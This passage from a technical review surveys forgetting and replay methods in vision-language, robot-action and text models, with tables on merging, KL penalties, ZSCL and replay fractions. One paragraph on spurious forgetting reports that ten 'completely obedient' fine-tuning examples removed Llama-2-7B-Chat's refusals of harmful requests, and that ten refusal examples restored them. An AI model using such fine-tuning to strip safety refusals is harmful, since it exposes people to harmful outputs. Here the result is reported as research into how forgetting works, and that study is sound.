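| π0.5 | 8.2 | 9.4 | 91.3 |
| Merged, one fraction per layer | 38.2 | 28.1 | 4.3 |
| Merged, one fraction per component | 48.7 | 29.5 | 90.2 |

The coarser merge, with one fraction per layer, restored much of the language ability but ruined the robot's movements. Plain averaging of PaliGemma with a related model, π0-FAST, did no better. With equal weights, the averaged model scored 21.7 percent on VQAv2 and failed every robot task.

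The finer merge undid most of the harm to language while lowering robot success by about one point, which shows that much of the damage was unnecessary for the robot's work. It doesn't prove that π0.5 still had the skill, because the method takes the missing information from PaliGemma's stored weights. Some skills came back less completely. On questions about the state of objects in robot scenes, PaliGemma scored 44.4 percent, π0.5 8.8 percent and the merged model 32.3 percent.

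### How quickly robot models relearn a task

*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* applies the relearning test to robots, using four LIBERO groups of ten simulated tasks each. In the first group, the robot moves a bowl from different places to a plate, and in the second it puts different groceries in a basket. The third has different goals, such as opening a drawer or turning on a stove, and the fourth has longer and more varied tasks. The models learned each group's ten tasks in order while replaying a fixed sample of demonstration steps from every earlier task. Each batch was half old data and half new.

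The table shows the average fall in success on earlier tasks, in points, over the first three groups. BC-Transformer is a robot model with about 15 million parameters, most of which started from random values.

| Demonstration steps stored per task | Approximate share of the task's data | π0 | GR00T N1.5 | BC-Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2% | 58 | 75 | 71 |
| 100 | 2% | 12 | 18 | 46 |
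| 1,000 | 20% | 0 | 2 | 26 |

The resistance to forgetting in the paper's title therefore depends on replay. With 10 stored steps per task, the large pre-trained models forgot roughly as much as the small one. Even with 100 stored steps, GR00T lost 53 points on the fourth group, which was harder.

To test relearning, the researchers took π0's vision-language backbone after it had learned one task and then the next, and retrained it on the first of the two. It regained its earlier peak performance in 6 to 11 percent of the steps it had originally needed. BC-Transformer needed 33 percent in one group and 136 to 187 percent in the others, so it usually took longer to relearn a task than to learn it the first time.

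This is good evidence that π0 retained something useful, although the retraining used the task's full set of demonstrations, so some of the recovery could be new learning. Pre-training alone can't explain why the second attempt was faster, because the first also started from a pre-trained backbone. But by the second attempt the backbone had been trained on more tasks of the same kind, which may have helped. A stricter comparison would include a backbone trained on all the neighbouring tasks but not the one in question. π0's language part and action head were also trained through LoRA, which may have limited the forgetting.

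The researchers swapped parts between versions of π0 to find the source of the forgetting, pairing the newer backbone with the older action head and the older backbone with the newer head. Both combinations did worse on the earlier task than the original pair and better than the fully updated one. Replacing the backbone did more harm than replacing the head in all four groups. The newer backbone may still have contained what the task needed, but in a form the older head could no longer use.

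All of these measurements concern earlier robot tasks, so they do not show whether π0 could still describe a photograph or answer a question about a chart. A model can lose those abilities and still do well on every LIBERO task, as π0.5 did in Aissi and colleagues' tests.

### Spurious forgetting in language models

The most carefully controlled relearning tests come from text-only models. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) define spurious forgetting as a fall in performance without a matching loss of knowledge. They pre-trained a model on invented biographies of 100,000 people, each with six facts such as a birthday and an employer, and taught it to answer questions about these people. They then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 training steps, accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100 percent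 to about 10 percent.

To find out whether the facts had survived, Zheng and colleagues briefly retrained the model on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Nobody can infer one person's birthday from another's, so a model that had lost the facts would have stayed near zero. Accuracy recovered to almost 100 percent when they retrained the model from its state after the first 150 steps of the new training, and to 96 percent when they retrained it from its state at the end. They conclude that the early steps had disrupted how the model applied its knowledge to questions but left the knowledge itself nearly intact.

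They found a similar effect in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Training it on ten examples that recast it as a completely obedient assistant reduced its rate of refusing harmful requests from 100 percent to zero. Then training it on ten refusals it had written before that change restored the rate to about 99 percent.

The biography experiment also shows which methods can prevent spurious forgetting. In every row below, accuracy on the new people was above 99 percent.

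| Training on the new people | Accuracy on the original people (%) |
|---|---|
| No protection | 11.2 |
| EWC | 13.5 |
| Subtracting part of the early weight changes | 22.6 |
| Freezing the seven lowest layers and stopping early | 44.2 |
| Replaying 20% of the old questions | 76.9 |
| Replaying 50% of the old questions | 80.6 |

Replaying old examples worked far better than any other method, even though the model had hardly lost any facts. Old examples can evidently help by keeping knowledge accessible as well as by refreshing it. Replaying 50 percent of the old questions instead of 20 percent added less than 4 points, as we would expect if the examples mostly served as practice in answering.

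### When the knowledge really disappears

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, found that skills were both hidden and erased in the same training run. They trained a text-only model on two sets of invented people, A and B, whose answers came from separate lists. They then taught it about new people whose answers came from B's list. Recall of A collapsed, partly recovered while training continued on the new people alone, then declined slowly and permanently.

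They explain the collapse with a small model of memory in which each fact has a key, standing for the person and the question, and a value, the answer. The keys are

$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i,$$

where $\mu$ is common to all facts and $e_i$ is particular to one. Since every key contains $\mu$, an update that favours the new answers moves the internal states of all the old facts in the same direction, at a speed proportional to $\alpha$. The old facts remain distinct from one another, but the model now prefers answers from the new list. Later in training this common shift starts to get in the way of telling the new facts apart, because a normalisation layer holds each state at a fixed length and a large shared part leaves less room for the particular part. Training then reduces the shift, and the old facts return.

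To test the explanation, Palit and colleagues took the change in the model's output scores for each old fact and subtracted the average change for all old facts of the same type. The collapse disappeared, leaving only the slow decline. The collapse was deeper at higher learning rates, so part of the benefit of a low rate may be that it prevents losses that would have reversed anyway.

They repeated the test on OLMo 2 1B, a pre-trained language model, using real facts it could already recall. Recall of these facts collapsed and then recovered after training on invented people with random employers and cities, but it never recovered after training on real products and their makers. This may be because a product's type helps predict its maker, so the common shift stayed useful. In both cases, removing the strongest direction from each weight update restored most of the old facts, while removing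 a random direction of the same size had no effect.

The slow decline is real loss, caused by changes particular to each fact. These changes accumulate during training, and no single correction can reverse them all. When the new answers came from both lists, recall of A and B fell slowly and steadily, with no collapse to undo. Zheng and colleagues' model also failed to recover the last 4 percent. These experiments involve isolated facts in fairly small models, so the proportion of real loss could be quite different for visual skills.

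Most of the evidence for real loss in robot models comes from their internal features. *Don't Blind Your VLA* (2025) reports that training on movements compresses varied features into a narrow range, and that robot models lose knowledge about subjects missing from the robot data. A broken answer format would not easily explain that pattern, because it ought to affect familiar and unfamiliar subjects alike. *Semantic Anchoring for Robotic Action Representations* (2026) uses probes and finds that training on movements alone leaves features less organised by task, and that clear clusters in the pre-trained model collapse. Less orderly features can still contain the information in a less readable form, so these changes are weaker evidence of loss than a failed attempt to relearn the skill.

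Yao and colleagues' retinal experiment offers more direct evidence. After unprotected training on other image types, a simple classifier trained on the model's fixed features did much worse on colour photographs than before, even though it could use labelled examples to adapt to the changed features.

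## Whether to retain the loss, the data or the model's outputs

A developer who uses replay has to choose which examples to replay and which loss to train on. Keeping the original objective settles both questions, since it means using the original loss on the original data. If those data are unavailable, the developer can compute the original loss on substitute data. The developer can also replace the original loss with a KL penalty, which keeps the model's predictions close to the old model's on whatever data are available. Most replay experiments retain at least two of the original loss, data and predictions, so their success doesn't show which of them mattered. The experiments that best separate them use text-only language models.

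### Two losses on the same text

As noted earlier, the next-token loss and the KL penalty have the same gradient on average when the old model wrote the replay text. Marek and colleagues derive this by writing out the divergence between the old and new models over whole texts $x$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{old}}\,\|\,p_{\text{new}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{old}}}\left[\log p_{\text{old}}(x)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{old}}}\left[-\log p_{\text{new}}(x)\right].$$

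The first term doesn't depend on the new weights, so training can't change it. The second is the average next-token loss on text that the old model generated. Lowering this loss therefore lowers the sum of the two terms by the same amount.

On text from any other source, the two losses differ. Let $d(v)$ be the share of cases in which token $v$ comes next in a given context in the replay text. On average, the next-token loss pushes the score of $v$ in proportion to $d(v) - p_{\text{new}}(v)$, and the KL penalty pushes it in proportion to $p_{\text{old}}(v) - p_{\text{new}}(v)$. Suppose the old model gives "the" a probability of 0.6 and "a" a probability of 0.3, but in the replay text "the" comes next in 20 percent of such cases and "a" in 70 percent. At the first training step, the new model is identical to the old one, so the KL penalty exerts no push. The next-token loss pushes "the" down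 and "a" up with a strength of 0.4 each, so it starts to change the model before the model has learned anything about the new task.

The two agree only on average, even on the old model's own text. In this example, the next-token loss is noisier because each sampled "the" raises the score of "the" and each sampled "a" lowers it.

Either loss is usually safe with the original data, because pre-training brought $p_{\text{old}}$ close to $d$ on average. The choice of loss should matter most when the developer has to use somebody else's data.

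### Real, substitute and self-generated text

Marek and colleagues first tested self-generated replay on a network with 2 million parameters. It learned four tasks with three-digit numbers in turn: adding them, reversing their digits, sorting their digits and adding them modulo 1,000. With ordinary training, learning each new task erased its ability to do the earlier ones. They then froze a copy of the network before each new task, used the copy to generate examples of the earlier tasks, and mixed these into the training. This eliminated the forgetting without any stored examples.

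They repeated the comparison with the 205-million-parameter language model from their LoRA test, pre-trained on 30 billion tokens of general web text and trained further on 10 million tokens of mathematics. With a KL penalty, the model's own text protected it as well as the real pre-training text did, and both led to less forgetting than any other method. The next-token loss was only slightly worse. The researchers had begun every pre-training text with a marker for its source collection, so they could use the same marker to make the model produce similar text. Outside developers often lack this advantage.

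Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which Meta tuned to follow instructions, is a more realistic case because its pre-training data are secret. Marek and colleagues trained it on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. For self-generated replay, they gave the original model only the token that marks the start of a text. It produced varied material resembling pre-training data, including a clinical trial title, an essay on Cinderella and some Python code. For substitute replay, they used the public pre-training data of another model, OLMo 3. They measured forgetting by average accuracy on three multiple-choice tests of science and general knowledge.

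The KL penalty almost eliminated forgetting, whether it was applied to the OLMo text or to the model's own text. The next-token loss on the OLMo text caused more forgetting than training on Verilog with no replay. Marek and colleagues suggest that this loss made the model learn a second new distribution in addition to Verilog, while the KL penalty only required its predictions to stay the same. The two losses should agree on average on the model's own text, so Marek and colleagues attribute the penalty's remaining advantage there to small batches and the noise of sampled tokens.

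Next-token replay on substitute text can also work well. Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained Qwen2.5 language models with LoRA on five writing tasks, such as simplifying a text or writing a headline, with 1,000 examples per task. For each new example, they replayed one passage from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. They also tried a KL penalty that compares the old and new models on the new task's prompts. The table averages over four model sizes from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Forgetting is the drop in average score across six general tests, and the gain is measured in points on a score of similarity to the reference answers.

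| Protection | Forgetting (points) | Gain on the new task (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.4 | 2.5 |
| Next-token loss on web text | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| KL penalty, weight 0.001 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| KL penalty, weight 0.01 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Web text and KL penalty, weight 0.001 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| Web text and KL penalty, weight 0.01 | −0.1 | 1.5 |

Here the next-token loss on substitute text removed about two thirds of the forgetting and barely reduced performance on the new task. The length of training may explain the difference from the Verilog result. Qwen trained on 1,000 short passages, which gave it little opportunity to learn the patterns of new text, whereas Llama trained on a much larger dataset until its validation loss began to rise. Qwen also forgot a lot without protection, so replay could do some harm and still have a large net benefit.

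Riemer and colleagues had less success with self-generated text, which they found too uniform to make a meaningful difference. They do not describe how they prompted the models, so it is hard to say why a start token alone was enough for Llama.

### The model's own answers

In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) offer a likely answer, that the prompts matter. They fine-tuned three text-only models with 3 to 4 billion parameters on 9,600 questions and answers about new facts from either engineering documents or recent biomedical articles. The training answers were short, and the models soon answered everything briefly. When asked for a letter urging a friend to vote, one model wrote a single sentence. Scores on four tests that require a written answer fell by an average of 35 points, but the MMLU score, which was based on the probabilities the models gave to the four options, fell by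 only 0.4 points.

To prevent this, the researchers had each original model answer 9,600 general instructions once and replayed those answers with a KL penalty. They also varied the text and the loss. In the table, forgetting is the average decline on five tests, with improvements counted as zero. IFEval measures how well a model follows instructions about the form of its answer.

| Replay text | Loss on it | Forgetting (points) | IFEval (change) | MMLU (change) | New facts (gain) |
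|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 28.1 | −44.9 | −0.4 | 15.2 |
| The new answers themselves | KL | 20.6 | −43.3 | +0.1 | 14.0 |
| Unprompted text from the model | KL | 9.2 | −14.2 | −0.8 | 15.6 |
| A dataset's answers to general instructions | Next-token | 7.5 | −7.4 | −5.3 | 15.7 |
| The model's answers to the same instructions | Next-token | 3.1 | −4.0 | −0.9 | 15.0 |
| The model's answers to the same instructions | KL | 2.4 | −2.6 | −1.3 | 15.5 |

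The last two rows confirm that the choice of loss makes little difference when the model wrote the text. The fourth and fifth rows use the same prompts and loss, and differ mainly in who wrote the answers. Replaying the dataset's answers led to more than twice as much forgetting as replaying the model's own. In one of the models, it lowered MMLU by 18 points in one domain and 12 in the other. This fits the explanation that next-token training on outside text teaches the model a new distribution. Replaying the dataset's answers was still far better than no replay, as in the Qwen experiments.

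Shi, Kou and Zhou found that using text the model generated without a prompt, as Marek and colleagues did for Llama, protected performance on MMLU, but scores still fell by 14 points on IFEval and 16 on a programming test. Marek and colleagues tested Llama only on multiple-choice questions, so they could have missed a similar loss. Shi, Kou and Zhou note that they tested this way of sampling within their own training set-up and did not reproduce the whole earlier method.

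Their five tests cover much the same abilities as the replayed instructions, which include mathematics, code and instruction-following. The experiments therefore don't show whether replay protects abilities that the instructions leave out, such as refusing harmful requests.

### Where to apply the KL penalty

A KL penalty that uses only the new data (the second row of the table) conflicts directly with the target loss, because the new task requires the model's answers to change on that data. A penalty on old text conflicts with the target loss only if the tasks compete for the same weights. Riemer and colleagues nearly eliminated forgetting with a penalty on the new data, but the setting that did so also lowered the gain from 2.5 to 1.8 points. A penalty weight of 0.1 lowered it to 0.7.

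*RL's Razor* (2025) reports that the divergence between the old and new models on the new task reliably predicts how much a model forgets, under both reinforcement learning and supervised training. This is a correlation between runs, so penalising the divergence may not reduce forgetting. Large training steps, for example, will probably change the model's answers on both the new task and the old ones. *Retaining by Doing* found that removing the KL penalty from reinforcement learning hardly changed the balance between learning and forgetting, except when Llama models trained on IFEval. This fits Luo and colleagues' point that a penalty on new questions doesn't measure how much the answers to old ones change.

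*InstructReplay* somewhat exaggerates the difference between applying the penalty to new answers and applying it to replayed answers. The new answers were so short that the penalty on them covered about a tenth as many tokens as the penalty on replayed answers.

A KL penalty also takes more compute than the next-token loss, because the old model has to process the same text. Riemer and colleagues estimate that full fine-tuning with the penalty takes about 1.5 times as much compute. LoRA avoids the need for a second copy of the model in memory, because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains only the added ones. On the evidence above, a developer who replays the model's own answers loses little by skipping the penalty.

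### Holding a contrastive model's similarities fixed

A contrastive model doesn't predict tokens, but its similarities between images and texts can serve as the outputs to preserve. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Preventing Zero-Shot Transfer Degradation in Continual Learning of Vision-Language Models*, did this with a method called ZSCL. For each image in a reference collection, both the original CLIP and the new model compute similarities $s_1, \dots, s_m$ to a set of texts and turn them into probabilities with a softmax. The added loss is

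$$L_{\text{image}} = -\sum_{j=1}^{m} p_{\text{old}}(j)\,\log p_{\text{new}}(j),$$

and a second loss does the same for each text over a batch of images. Since $p_{\text{old}}$ is fixed, minimising this is the same as minimising a KL penalty. (The paper prints the two distributions in the opposite order, presumably by mistake, because the loss would then be lowest if the new model put all its probability on a single text.)

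The researchers trained CLIP on 11 classification tasks, one after another, including aircraft, satellite images, flowers, food and handwritten digits. They measured retention mainly by zero-shot accuracy on the tasks that the model had not yet been trained on. In the table, the row marked "Nothing" is plain training. Only full ZSCL also limits changes to the weights.

| What training holds fixed | Reference texts | Zero-shot accuracy (%) |
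|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP, no training | | 69.4 |
| Nothing | | 44.6 |
| The vectors themselves | ImageNet class names | 47.6 |
| Similarities from the model before the latest task | ImageNet class names | 53.9 |
| Similarities from the original CLIP | ImageNet class names | 56.8 |
| Similarities from the original CLIP | Random sentences | 58.7 |
| Similarities from the original CLIP | Captions from the web | 58.9 |
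| Similarities and weights (full ZSCL) | Captions from the web | 68.1 |

Random sentences worked almost as well as real captions, so ZSCL can preserve zero-shot ability even with data on which the original contrastive loss would be meaningless because no image has a correct caption. After several tasks, the latest model has already drifted from the original CLIP, so using its similarities as the target preserves that drift.

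Accuracy was higher when the reference images were more varied. It was 56.8 percent with images from all 1,000 ImageNet classes, 53.1 percent with images from a single class, and 54.7 percent with images of flowers alone. iCaRL, an older method that stores images from earlier fine-tuning tasks, reached only 50.4 percent. Its stored images reinforce what the model learned in those tasks but cover little of what it had learned before them.

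Retaining the similarities recovered a little over half of the lost accuracy. Penalising changes to the weights and averaging the weights during training recovered most of the rest. With the full method, the model also averaged 83.6 percent on the 11 tasks it had learned, compared with 77.3 percent after unprotected training. Zheng, Ma and colleagues did not test ordinary contrastive replay on general image-caption pairs, so the experiment doesn't show whether retaining outputs works better than retaining the original loss when a developer could do either.

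CLIP can't generate its own reference images, but a separate image generator can supply them. *Synthetic Data is an Elegant GIFT for Continual Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses Stable Diffusion to make images from the names of learned classes and a range of other visual concepts. These images stand in for data from earlier tasks and the missing pre-training data. *LoRA-Loop* (2025) uses LoRA to adapt the generator to each task and keeps only images that pass a confidence test. Both methods avoid storing old images, but the knowledge they can protect depends on what Stable Diffusion can draw and which concepts the developer thinks to include.

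### Choosing the replay collection

Roth and colleagues kept CLIP's original loss and changed the data. In FoMo-in-Flux, their benchmark of 20 successive updates, they compared four public sources of general image-caption pairs: LAION-400M, CC-3M, CC-12M and DataComp-Small. They cut each source to 2 million pairs and gave it the same share of the training mixture. The choice of source hardly affected how much the model learned, but it changed zero-shot accuracy on held-out datasets by up to 2.4 points. DataComp-Small gave the highest accuracy.

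DataComp-Small did better than LAION-400M, even though LAION-400M is closer to LAION-2B, the data the starting model had learned from. Roth and colleagues suspect this is because DataComp-Small was unfiltered and so kept more languages and cultures, but they did not test this directly. If they are right, a varied substitute can be better than a small sample of something closer to the original data, much as varied reference images were better for ZSCL.

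The result also qualifies the lesson from Llama and Verilog. Using substitute captions with the original loss did no obvious harm to CLIP, perhaps because web captions from different collections resemble one another more than Llama's undisclosed training data resemble OLMo's. The benchmark doesn't show whether holding the old model's similarities fixed would have worked better on the same pairs, because Roth and colleagues left such methods out. They cited earlier evidence that these methods don't help when a developer can store as much old data as needed.

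### Whether some objectives forget less

Two older studies suggest that the original loss itself affects how much a model forgets. *CTP* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) trained an image-text model on about a million product listings, one industry at a time, starting with household goods and ending with electronics. Training combined a contrastive loss with masked-word prediction. The researchers compared this model with one trained on all nine industries at once.

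Sequential training scored 56.9 and joint training 80.1 on matching pictures with their descriptions, which depends on the contrastive loss. The scores were 62.2 and 63.8 on finding products of the same category from combined image and text features, which masked-word prediction trains. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the combined features resist forgetting much better. They suggest that masked-word prediction is more stable because it chooses from the same fixed vocabulary in every industry. A contrastive model trained on one industry never has to distinguish that industry's products from another's.

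The two tests differ too much to establish this. Finding the right description among thousands is harder than finding another product of the same category, and a model can lose fine distinctions while keeping broad ones. Both losses also trained the same network. Because the model started without any image-text pre-training, the experiment tests whether it retained what it learned from earlier industries, not whether it retained general skills.

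However, the replay results support their explanation of the contrastive loss. Storing 10,000 old pairs, about 1 percent of the data, raised the matching score from 56.9 to 66.6, because old products could again serve as wrong answers. The researchers' method, which also keeps the new model's similarities close to the previous model's, reached 64.9 without stored pairs and 70.6 with them. Combining old data with old outputs worked best, as it did in Yao and colleagues' retinal experiment.

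In *Continual Pre-Training Mitigates Forgetting in Language and Vision*, Cossu, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2022) compared supervised training with self-supervised training, in which the model learns without human labels. They took three image networks pre-trained on ImageNet and continued training them in five stages on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs. ResNet and ViT learned to name the species, while BEiT learned to fill in hidden parts of the picture. They then measured how well each network recognised objects in CORe50, an unrelated dataset, after either fine-tuning the whole network or training only a simple classifier on its fixed features.

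| Network | Continued training | Whole network fine-tuned, before and after (%) | Fixed features, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | Supervised | 94.72 → 74.35 | 82.50 → 22.01 |
| ViT | Supervised | 90.56 → 77.42 | 91.90 → 48.25 |
| BEiT | Self-supervised | 90.15 → 86.46 | 52.75 → 52.51 |

ViT and BEiT are both 12-layer transformers, so comparing them is more informative than comparing either with ResNet. After full fine-tuning, BEiT lost 3.7 points and ViT lost 13.1. RoBERTa and BERT, two language models that had learned by filling in hidden words, also lost little when trained further on scientific abstracts. Their scores on tests of sentiment and inference after fine-tuning fell by less than a point.

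But Cossu and colleagues did not measure what the image networks learned from iNaturalist. BEiT may have retained more because it changed less, and a network that learned nothing would have scored perfectly on this test. BEiT's fixed features were also much less useful than ViT's at the start, and only slightly more useful at the end. Fine-tuning on CORe50 can also restore what a network lost, whereas users expect CLIP or a vision-language model to keep its skills without further training.

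Training without human labels does not generally prevent forgetting either. CLIP's contrastive loss needs no class labels, yet in the C-CLIP experiments the model lost 44 points of ImageNet accuracy after training on two new datasets. Forgetting more plausibly depends on whether the loss's set of possible answers changes with the data. Next-token prediction has a fixed vocabulary, which should help, but PaLM-E and VILA's caption runs show that a model trained with it can still forget a great deal.

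### What remains untested on large multimodal models

None of these studies compares next-token replay with a KL penalty on the same image-text data in a vision-language model with billions of parameters. Zheng, Ma and colleagues left token-predicting models for future work. Marek and colleagues tested models no larger than the one-billion-parameter Llama and mostly taught them a single new task.

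The gap matters because developers of vision-language models usually replay answers that their model did not write, using the next-token loss. *VILA* did this with FLAN, and Li and colleagues did it with the LLaVA instructions. In *InstructReplay*, this kind of replay was clearly better than none, but the model forgot more than twice as much as when it replayed its own answers. A vision-language model can also write its own answers if the developer supplies the pictures and a wide enough range of questions. Aissi and colleagues came close to this when they used PaliGemma's captions and KL penalties to merge PaliGemma with π0.5, but they trained only the merging fractions and did not compare different kinds of replay.

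In robot models, a KL penalty can preserve a backbone's text answers, but a flow-matching head outputs a direction of movement rather than token probabilities, so its outputs need a different measure of change. Self-generated replay is possible if the model can also produce images. *Data-Free Continual Learning for World Action Model with Rectified Generative Replay* (2026) starts from a video generator that predicts both what the robot will see and how it should move. Given only the instruction for an earlier task, the model generates a first camera image, then the next few images, then the matching movements, and repeats this until it has a complete practice run. While the model learns each new task, the researchers keep training it to predict the first image from the instruction so that it can still generate these runs.

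## How much replay is needed and what it costs the target task

Replay leaves fewer training steps for the target task unless the developer trains for longer. If a fraction $\rho$ of all steps uses old data, keeping the same number of target steps multiplies the length of training by $1/(1-\rho)$. With a replay fraction of 0.25, for example, 1,000 target steps require about 1,333 steps in total. If the total is fixed at 1,000 steps, 750 are left for the target task.

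| Replay fraction | Total steps that keep 1,000 target steps | Target steps in a budget of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,010 | 990 |
| 5% | 1,053 | 950 |
| 10% | 1,111 | 900 |
| 25% | 1,333 | 750 |
| 50% | 2,000 | 500 |
| 75% | 4,000 | 250 |

The number of steps rises slowly at first and then steeply as the share of replay increases. Going from no replay to 10 percent adds 111 steps, while going from 50 to 60 percent adds 500.

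The table assumes that old and new steps need the same amount of computation. In multimodal training they often don't, because an image can take up hundreds of tokens, so a batch of pictures needs much more computation than a batch of short texts. Papers also report replay in different units. One old example for every four new ones is a replay fraction of 20 percent, not 25.

Replay can replace some of the training steps on target data without reducing how much the model learns from that data. When the target dataset is small, the model goes through it several times, and the last passes may improve the model little or make it overfit. The effect of replay on the target task therefore has to be measured.

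### Pre-training data and earlier updates

Roth and colleagues measured the effects of replay on CLIP, a multimodal model, over a series of 20 updates called FoMo-in-Flux. They kept the compute budget fixed and varied the shares of new data, data from earlier updates and general pre-training data, so a larger share of one meant less of the others. The table compares four mixtures with the default of equal thirds, with changes given in points. The paper describes the outcome for the last two mixtures without giving figures.

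| General pre-training data | New data | Earlier updates | New subjects | Zero-shot accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 34% | 33% | reference | reference |
| 5% | 48% | 47% | +2.2 | −0.3 |
| 50% | 50% | 0% | −14 | −2.5 |
| 80% | 10% | 10% | no better overall | no better overall |
| 0% | 10% | 90% | best balance | best balance |

Cutting the general data from a third to 5 percent barely reduced zero-shot accuracy and allowed more learning. Removing the data from earlier updates did far more harm, even though the share of new data rose to half.

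Much of that harm follows from how the benchmark measures learning. The score for new subjects averages over everything taught in all 20 updates, and by the end about 95 percent of that material comes from earlier updates. Without stored examples from those updates, the loss has no term for that material. General web images cannot replace the stored examples because they include few microscope slides or traffic signs.

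The fall in zero-shot accuracy is more surprising, because that mixture contained more general data than the default. The stored pairs likely make each batch more varied, since they cover dozens of subjects and the new data in any one update cover only a few. The order of the updates had a similar effect. When Roth and colleagues presented whole datasets one after another, zero-shot accuracy ended as low as 62.8 percent, compared with about 64.4 percent when they shuffled the subjects across updates.

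All the mixtures used the original contrastive loss, including the one without any general pre-training data. That mixture's success suggests that CLIP can do without its original data if it continues to train on a sufficiently varied collection. But this may be easier on this benchmark than elsewhere, because several of the held-out tests resemble the training datasets. For example, the model trains on CIFAR-100 and one collection of traffic signs, and the held-out tests include CIFAR-10 and another collection of traffic signs. A developer who continues pre-training only once also has no earlier updates to replay, so general data are the only protection.

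A very low replay fraction can be too little, as *SuRe* (2025) shows with text-only models that learn a series of tasks. With randomly chosen stored examples, final accuracy was 73.4 percent when the model saw one old example for every two new ones, and 66.6 percent when it saw one for every 16, a replay fraction of about 6 percent. Storing the examples the model predicted worst raised these figures to 74.2 and 68.4 percent. Better selection thus helped about twice as much at the lower fraction, but it recovered only a small part of the lost accuracy. When the researchers also averaged the weights over training, selection helped about equally at both fractions.

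### How far one percent goes

For a single round of fine-tuning on a small dataset, replaying 1 percent of the original data may be enough. In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025) pre-trained text-only models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned them on 12 kinds of text, using 300,000 to 30 million tokens of each, and replayed original text at fractions from zero to 5 percent. They measured forgetting when the loss on held-out target text was lowest.

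A single formula describes the results:

$$L_{\text{old}}^{\text{after}} = L_{\text{old}}^{\text{before}} + A\,\frac{D^{\beta}}{\big((1+B\rho)N\big)^{\alpha}} + E.$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of distinct target tokens. The researchers fitted the other constants separately for each kind of text. Forgetting decreases with model size and increases with the size of the target dataset, because with more data the model trains for longer before its target loss reaches a minimum.

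In this formula, replay has the same effect on forgetting as making the model larger. The constant $B$ ranges from 263 for legal text to 9,135 for mathematics problems, so 1 percent replay is equivalent to multiplying the number of parameters by 3.6 to 92. Bethune and colleagues suggest that replay reserves some of the network's parameters for the old data, which those parameters already fit well. The formula describes the losses accurately, but that doesn't show that the network reserves parameters this way.

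The fitted constants give the following rises in pre-training loss for the smallest model after fine-tuning on 30 million tokens.

| New text | No replay | 0.1% replay | 1% replay | 5% replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 1.82 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Scientific papers | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Wikipedia | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.08 |

Replay helps most where the new text is least like the pre-training data. Its benefit is limited because the constant $E$ (0.05 or 0.06) remains no matter how much data the developer replays. Bethune and colleagues attribute $E$ to a learning rate higher than the one at the end of pre-training. At that rate, further training on the original data alone would also raise the loss slightly.

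Replay at these levels hardly affected the target loss. The researchers could predict that loss with an average error of 0.9 percent without using the replay fraction. In some runs, particularly with small models and little target data, a little replay lowered the loss.

Replay can involve very little old text. In one run with 1 percent replay, the model reached its best target loss after about 600,000 replayed tokens. But when Bethune and colleagues limited the pool of old text to as little as 32,000 tokens and fine-tuned on a large dataset, the model trained on the same passages so often that it memorised them, and its loss on other pre-training text rose.

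The formula extrapolates well within the range of these experiments. With constants fitted to models of up to 334 million parameters and datasets of up to 3 million tokens, it predicted the old loss of larger models on larger datasets with an error of 0.8 percent. Continued pre-training lies far outside that range. For a model with 12 billion parameters and 5 billion tokens of legal text, the formula predicts that the old loss will rise by about 0.09 without replay. Thede and colleagues trained almost exactly such a model and measured a rise of 0.55. Their learning rate and stopping rule also differed, so size is not the only possible reason for the gap.

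PaLM-E is another reason not to treat 1 percent replay as a general rule. Its smallest version lost most of its ability to generate answers even though half a percent of its training data was Wikipedia text.

### Fixed fractions over billions of tokens

Thede and colleagues measured how replay affects the target task in a long training run, again with text only. They continued pre-training Nemotron-12B, an Nvidia language model whose pre-training data is available, for 12.4 billion tokens. Every run had the same length, so runs with more replay included less legal text. The last column gives the average drop in accuracy across tests of knowledge, reasoning, common sense and languages.

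| Replay fraction | Loss on legal text | Rise in loss on general text | Fall on general tests (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.492 | | |
| 0% | 0.972 | 0.553 | 12.2 |
| 10% | 0.967 | 0.125 | 6.7 |
| 20% | 0.970 | 0.082 | 5.5 |
| 50% | 0.992 | 0.024 | 3.6 |

Ten percent replay removed more than three quarters of the rise in loss on general text without hurting performance on the target task. It did less to restore test scores. Even with 50 percent replay, test scores still fell by 3.6 points, although loss on general text had barely risen. A developer who chose the replay fraction from loss alone would probably set it too low.

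With half of the legal training steps replaced by replay, the model still made 96 percent of the improvement on legal text that it made without replay. This is probably because the run without replay repeated much of the same text. The legal collection holds about 5 billion tokens, so that run went through it roughly two and a half times, while the run with half replay still saw everything at least once. On German text, 65 percent replay left too few steps for one full pass, and the model made 88 percent of the improvement it made without replay.

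A developer who is also choosing the size of the model can spend computation on a larger model instead of more replay. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* keeps all the new data and adds replay, so making replay 25 percent of the training data takes 1.33 times the computation, and 50 percent takes twice as much. Among models of the same size, more replay improved both retention and learning. For large models, though, going beyond 25 percent was a worse use of computation than training a bigger model. This matters less to someone adapting an existing model, whose size is fixed.

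### Letting the model's losses set the fraction

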